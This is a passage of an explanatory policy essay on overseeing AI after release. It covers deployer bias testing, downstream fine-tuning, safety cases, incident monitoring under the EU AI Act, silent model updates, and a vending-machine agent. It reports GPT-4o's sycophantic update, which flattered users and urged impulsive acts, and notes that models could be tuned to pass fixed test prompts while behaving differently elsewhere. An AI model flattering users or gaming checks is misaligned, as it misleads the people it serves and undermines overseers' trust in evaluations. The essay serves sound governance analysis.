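Such disclosure would address a weakness in leaving assessment to deployers. Suppose ten employers use the same model and it marks down the same applicant every time. Each employer sees only its own rejection, so only someone who knows that all ten use the model can discover why the applicant never gets an interview.

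Raman and colleagues ask deployers which social groups their users belong to, how the system adapts its answers to each user, and what people use it for. Collecting data on social groups is awkward for a benefits office, because a claimant with an uncertain immigration status may not want to tell a chatbot her nationality. Raman and colleagues propose collecting as little of this data as possible and restricting who can see it.

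The amended AI Act takes a similar approach. A deployer may process sensitive data to look for bias only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The Act permits such checks but doesn't require the deployer to make them.

Raman and colleagues classify evaluations by whether they take place before or after release, use real or artificial data, and are run by insiders or outsiders. Each combination reveals different faults. Before launch, the office's staff could replay past questions, or ask the same question in fluent and in broken English. An outside welfare-rights group could try to provoke bad answers. After launch, the office could collect reports of harm and audit all the conversations for problems that nobody had reported.

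Raman and colleagues prefer procedural duties like these to a required result, such as a rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's. That is sensible when the right measure of fairness varies between uses. But New York's bias audit law also imposes a procedural duty, requiring employers to calculate and publish this ratio, and the city still missed most of the potential violations. Raman and colleagues add that the law exempts tools with human oversight, which research has often found ineffective at preventing bias.

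### Companies that modify a model

The chatbot's supplier might fine-tune the model on the office's old letters so that it writes in their style. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Other modifications make a model more capable, such as by teaching it to use new tools. In one study the paper cites, most such changes improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

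They consider three ways to deal with this, which governments could combine:

- Regulate the companies that modify models. They might have to register, test the modified model or report incidents, and a regulator could act directly against a dangerous change. But there are a great many of them. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023 alone. Many of these companies also can't see enough of the original model to know what they have broken.
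- Regulate the original developer. It could have to test what fine-tuning does to its safeguards, vet customers, and withdraw access from those who make prohibited changes. This is much harder once people can download the weights. A cautious developer might also forbid useful modifications.
- Clarify who is liable for harm, or issue voluntary guidance. Either would spare small companies new rules, but liability usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and companies can ignore guidance.

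Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend guidance for everyone, duties for original developers, and direct regulation of modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They concede that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This scarcity is a reason to start with light duties. The chatbot's supplier shouldn't need a licence to change the tone of a letter, but it should repeat the safety tests afterwards and give the office the results.

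Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the EU's rough threshold for counting a modified model as a new one, which is that the modification uses a third of the computation that trained the original. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so few companies will reach the threshold. The supplier would still be responsible for its chatbot as a system. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines for the separate question of when an update to a system is large enough to need a new assessment, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

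### Joining the developer's evidence to the deployer's

By now the developer has tested the model, the supplier has tested the chatbot, and the office has tested it on local questions. Someone has to put these results together. Engineers in fields such as aviation do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

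McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case for AI made of separate modules, so that different organisations can supply different parts. For the benefits chatbot, the modules might look like this:

| Module | What it has to show | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits justify the remaining risks, including those to fairness and privacy | The office, with claimants' representatives |
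| System safety | Reviewers and other safeguards catch enough wrong answers | The office |
| Model for this purpose | The model answers correctly from the current benefit rules | The supplier |
| General-purpose model | The model's dangerous abilities are under control | The developer |

Each module relies on the ones below it. The office can argue that its reviewers catch enough errors only if it knows roughly how many errors the chatbot makes and what kind they are. This structure would let the developer write its module once for thousands of deployers, and the office wouldn't have to repeat tests of whether the AI would help with biological weapons.

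Connecting the modules requires turning the developer's findings into specific faults that the office can look for. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method from the chemical industry, in which engineers ask what prompts such as "omission" and "too much" would mean for each flow of material in a plant. In benefits advice, an omission might be an answer that leaves out the deadline for an appeal, and "too much" might be an overstated payment. If the developer reported that its model tends to drop details from long documents, the office would know to test deadlines first.

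At present, developers' reports are seldom much use for this. The safety frameworks that McDermid and colleagues reviewed focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and largely leave out the context of use. A developer may report that attempts to get round a model's safeguards rarely succeed, but the office learns nothing from this about appeal deadlines. McDermid and colleagues say that translating general weaknesses into specific faults is a research problem. They want software that inserts simulated faults and traces the effects, because they say engineers can't do such analysis by hand for so many fast-changing applications.

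Two modules can also share a weakness. Suppose the supplier adds a second language model to check the first one's answers, and both learned an outdated benefit rule from the same training data. The checker will approve the mistake, and an argument that counts the checker as an independent safeguard will be wrong. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models can share a weakness if they were trained on the same data.

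A safety case can also stop being true. If the developer changes the model, perhaps without announcing it, the office's 4% applies only to the old version of the chatbot. The supplier's module would need new tests, and the office would need to know about the change.

Sometimes there is no deployer to write the upper modules. A claimant might ask a general assistant on her phone, instead of the office's chatbot, whether a new job will end her benefit. The AI Act does not treat people as deployers when their use is purely personal, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and nobody would expect her to write an impact assessment. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators concentrate on direct uses like this one. But no caseworker will read the assistant's answer, and even if the developer has the conversation in its logs, it won't find out whether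 she turned down the job.

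## Monitoring and correcting after release

If the claimant later discovers that the assistant was wrong, she may complain. If enough people make similar complaints, the developer could learn of a use it never thought to test. Monitoring after release is therefore a good answer to the worry about contexts nobody can foresee, provided people notice the harm and can stop it.

Medicines regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it, because a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe how the US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations to data on whole populations. The agency can then add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. They also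 cite evidence that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, they report, incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow, which suggests that collecting reports does little good if nobody has the means to act on them.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. These organisations may discover some misuses only after people have been harmed, even though they could have foreseen them before release.

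### From a signal to a correction

Suppose people begin asking a general assistant how quickly they can stop taking a prescribed sleeping pill, and it tells some of them to stop at once, which can cause withdrawal symptoms. The developer never tested this use. Putting it right takes five steps:

1. Collect signals, such as complaints, reports from doctors and samples of conversations.
2. Detect a pattern. Somebody has to notice that several patients with the same symptoms asked the same assistant.
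3. Trace the cause. The model may have learned bad advice, or the assistant's search tool may be retrieving an outdated leaflet.
4. Correct the model or the deployment. The developer could retrain the model, return to an earlier version, or have the assistant refer these users to a pharmacist.
5. Check the correction. The bad advice should stop, and the assistant should still answer harmless questions about medicines.

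A provider that checks only accuracy after an update can wrongly conclude that the update succeeded. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors who have to talk to patients' families.

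Changes like these can count as a substantial modification under the AI Act and require a new assessment. Ferrario argues that they make the triage system a different system unless its documents allowed for them. Twelve healthcare institutions in the country have bought licences for it. If each modifies its copy, a fault found in one may not exist in the others, and a correction that works in one may fail elsewhere.

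### Who holds the information

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information about AI in use. In the sleeping-pill case, different people would hold each kind.

| Information | Example | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies have integrated the model | Which health apps use it, and how much | The host, the company that runs the model on its servers |
| How people use each application | Users ask about stopping medicines | The company that makes the application |
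| Incidents and effects | Patients have withdrawal symptoms | Patients, doctors and health authorities |

OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also makes the application, so it can see how the model is integrated and used. In other cases, several companies each have part of this information. For example, Mistral developed Mistral Large, Microsoft hosts it, and other companies build applications on it. A host also receives users' data, but its customers expect it to keep that data private.

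None of these parties can easily identify the problem alone. The doctor may not know that the patient consulted an assistant, and the application's maker can read the advice but doesn't know what the patient did next. Stein and colleagues want governments to link this information, starting with basic figures such as how much each industry uses a model. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, a possible precedent. AI companies may object that such figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

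Governments could ask for the data or require it by law. Requests are quicker to arrange, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Stein and colleagues admit that it is hard to know in advance which reporting system will work best. They suggest that governments start cheaply, by collecting public reports of harm, and improve the system as they learn.

### How many people come to harm before an alarm

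Monitoring can find a harmful use only after it has begun, and usually after it has hurt somebody. To put invented numbers on the example, suppose 10,000 people a day ask about stopping the pills, one answer in 500 harms someone, 2% of those harmed report it, and the developer investigates after ten reports.

$$\text{reports per day} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 2\% = 0.4$$

Ten reports take 25 days on average to arrive. The fault harms 20 people a day, so it harms 500 before the tenth report triggers the alarm. If tracing and correcting the fault takes another 14 days, 280 more people are harmed.

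More generally, with $N$ uses a day, a harm rate $h$, a reported share $r$ and $k$ reports needed for an alarm, the delay $T$ in days and the number harmed $H$ are

$$T = \frac{k}{N h r}, \qquad H = N h T = \frac{k}{r}$$

The number of uses and the harm rate cancel out of $H$. Harm from a more popular product is detected sooner, but about the same number of people are harmed before then. The more popular product harms more people while the problem is being corrected.

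| Uses per day | Time to alarm | Harmed before alarm | Harmed during a 14-day correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nearly 7 years | 500 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 25 days | 500 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 hours | 500 | 28,000 |

Correcting problems faster therefore helps most with a very popular product, while getting a higher share of harms reported helps most with a rare use. If 20% of the people harmed reported it, only 50 would be harmed before the developer investigated. The developer could also investigate after fewer reports, but would waste more time on false alarms.

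Software that reads every conversation and detects half of the harmful answers would bring the number down to 20. But it would have to identify the advice as dangerous, which is hard for a use nobody foresaw. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that people report harm on the day it happens and that the developer realises the ten reports concern the same fault.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

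In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

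Most of the checks before release were encouraging:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

The measurements looked good, but OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of some testers' impressions. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

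The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which is much quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

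OpenAI reversed the update five days after releasing it, which was fast, but conditions were unusually good. The fault was noticeable, the company controlled both the model and the application, and it had an earlier version ready. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short-lived fault could reach many of them. OpenAI's longer account does not estimate how many people the update harmed.

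The episode is some of the best evidence that real use can reveal uses that developers have underestimated. OpenAI says it learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. But users often like flattery, so a company that monitored only their ratings might have mistaken the fault for an improvement.

OpenAI now promises to test for sycophancy, to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good, and sometimes to offer new models to volunteers first. The formula above suggests that volunteers could help because they should report a larger share of what goes wrong. Releasing a model to fewer people doesn't by itself reduce the number harmed before an alarm, because $H$ doesn't depend on the number of users.

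### Duties after release in EU law

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data, from deployers or other sources, on how the system performs. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets this out in a monitoring plan. The text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the high-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring.

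Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report one as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also fixed limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. They appear on the European Commission's *Article 73* page:

| Serious incident | Latest time to report |
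|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Reports usually go to the authority of the country where the incident happened, but under the European Union's July amendments, the AI Office receives those about systems it supervises.

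A single serious incident triggers the duty to report, but the deadlines don't help while nobody is aware of the incident. If 2% of harms lead to a report, an average of 50 people will be harmed before the first report arrives. Incident reporting also starts only when the other high-risk duties do, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Developers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, access a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's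 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must also keep their risk management up to date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat the full risk process before a significant update to a model. This requirement might not have covered the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, because OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle. Flattery is also not on the list of serious incidents, although it could lead to one that is, such as serious harm to someone's health.

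### How often organisations find their own failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of post-release monitoring in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and left out scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the incident reports for evidence relevant to the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law, and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

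Of 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Only 24 (5%) came to light through an organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after outsiders had exposed the harm.

These figures do not measure how often the law was broken, because the high-risk duties had not begun and news reports may omit monitoring that took place. Failures that a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter the database, so the true share discovered internally is probably higher than 5%. For data protection, 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents had too little information recorded to judge.

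Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing incidents by who detected them. Of the incidents that organisations detected themselves, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. But the software counted the way an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so much of this gap follows from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues also point out that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. The more useful result is that outsiders discovered most of the publicly known failures, so rules that make it harder for them to investigate could do real damage.

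### Updates that nobody announces

To trace a fault, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running when the fault appeared. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can find this out in *Silent Updates*. They scored nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about how they label, document and retire versions. They also assessed seven companies that host models. One researcher did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary paid access, and the other checked the evidence.

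On average, developers earned 44% of the available points. Some of the results were:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version labels for its models | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| The exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish a good deal about safety, but a hospital can't verify that the published results apply to the model behind its software. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at a given time.

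The study measures disclosure, so it does not show how many undisclosed changes the companies made. It does show that better disclosure is possible. The hosting company Replicate gives each version a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version has not changed. Companies could adopt something similar without publishing their models.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

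- If an update greatly changes the model's abilities or how often it refuses requests, or adds a dangerous ability, the developer repeats the full evaluation.
- If answers to a fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit, it updates the documentation.
- If it changes another part of the system, such as a filter or the standing instructions, it discloses this within a fixed time.

A test like this might have flagged the GPT-4o update, regardless of how subtle OpenAI expected it to be, but only if some of the prompts invited flattery. Developers could also train their models to behave consistently on known prompts while their behavior changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting trusted outsiders keep some secret. Outsiders would also need permission to test, and six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could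 be read that way. The researchers therefore want legal protection for testing in the public interest.

### Harm that is too sudden or too slow

The formula for $H$ assumes that a developer can learn from a few harms and prevent the rest. Learning from the first harm is little use if that harm is an engineered pandemic. Monitoring can still help by catching near misses, such as someone who repeatedly tries to get help with a pathogen and fails. Stein and colleagues count near misses among the incidents worth tracking. They warn that a published report could also teach other attackers what to try, and recommend that organisations coordinate how they share such information. For harms this severe, though, most of the protection has to come before release.

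Slow harms raise the opposite problem. A lonely teenager who spends more and more time with a companion app may never have anything definite to report, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. If nobody reports a harm, $r$ is zero and the alarm never goes off. The proposed remedies don't depend on victims recognising the harm. Governments can survey affected groups, or compare regions that use AI heavily with regions that don't. Data on use could also show that many employers rely on the same few CV screeners. Stein and colleagues also mention an ombudsman who would take complaints about AI from people who do suspect something.

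Comparisons between regions are hard to interpret. If unemployment rises faster where companies use more AI, AI may be the cause, or those regions may depend on industries that were already declining. By the time researchers rule out other explanations, the harm may have lasted for years.

### Private conversations and models nobody can recall

Better monitoring often requires reading what people type, but someone asking about sleeping pills has good reason to want privacy. Users can choose to donate their conversations, as the people in WildChat did. Software can also remove identifying details or report only totals, such as the number of questions about stopping a medicine. Both approaches make it harder to monitor safety, because people with embarrassing problems are probably less willing to donate, and a total may leave out the detail that explains why an answer was harmful.

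Some models can't be corrected once they are released. Under the AI Act, a recall means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, while a withdrawal means stopping its further supply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer that has published a model's weights can remove them from its website, but it can't disable the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies at least don't change unless their owner changes them, so a hospital that runs one knows which version it has.

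Stein and colleagues point out that many people run open models through cloud companies, which can still monitor use and could stop offering a dangerous version. Watermarks, which mark text or images as AI-made, could help investigators trace some of the use that happens elsewhere. Neither measure works against someone who runs the model on their own computer and removes the watermark. A developer therefore has to judge before publication whether a fault that it can never fix would be acceptable.

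Even a closed model can remain available after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. That was an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency a developer would need agreements that let it reach every host quickly.

### Agents in new surroundings

Monitoring an AI agent in one place may reveal little about how it will behave in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and at one point offered to deliver products in person. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system then ran a vending machine at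 the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

Anthropic had followed the cycle described earlier by collecting signals, making corrections and checking that they worked. But it had checked them only in its own offices, and the journalists were a different set of customers. The experiment was small, but an agent that buys supplies for a hospital could have the same weakness.

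Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that occasional oversight is inadequate for agents that act continuously. Article 72's duty to study interactions between AI systems would help, but it covers only high-risk systems, and many agents, including one that runs a vending machine, may not qualify as high-risk. Stein and colleagues support activity logs, and identifiers that show when someone is dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. With these, an investigator could reconstruct why the vending machine agent placed a particular order.

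A deployer can use logs to explain a bad purchase after the agent has made it. It can also limit the loss, even from mistakes nobody anticipated, by capping what the agent can spend and requiring a person to approve anything unusual. The cap has to suit the business, so each deployer must set its own.
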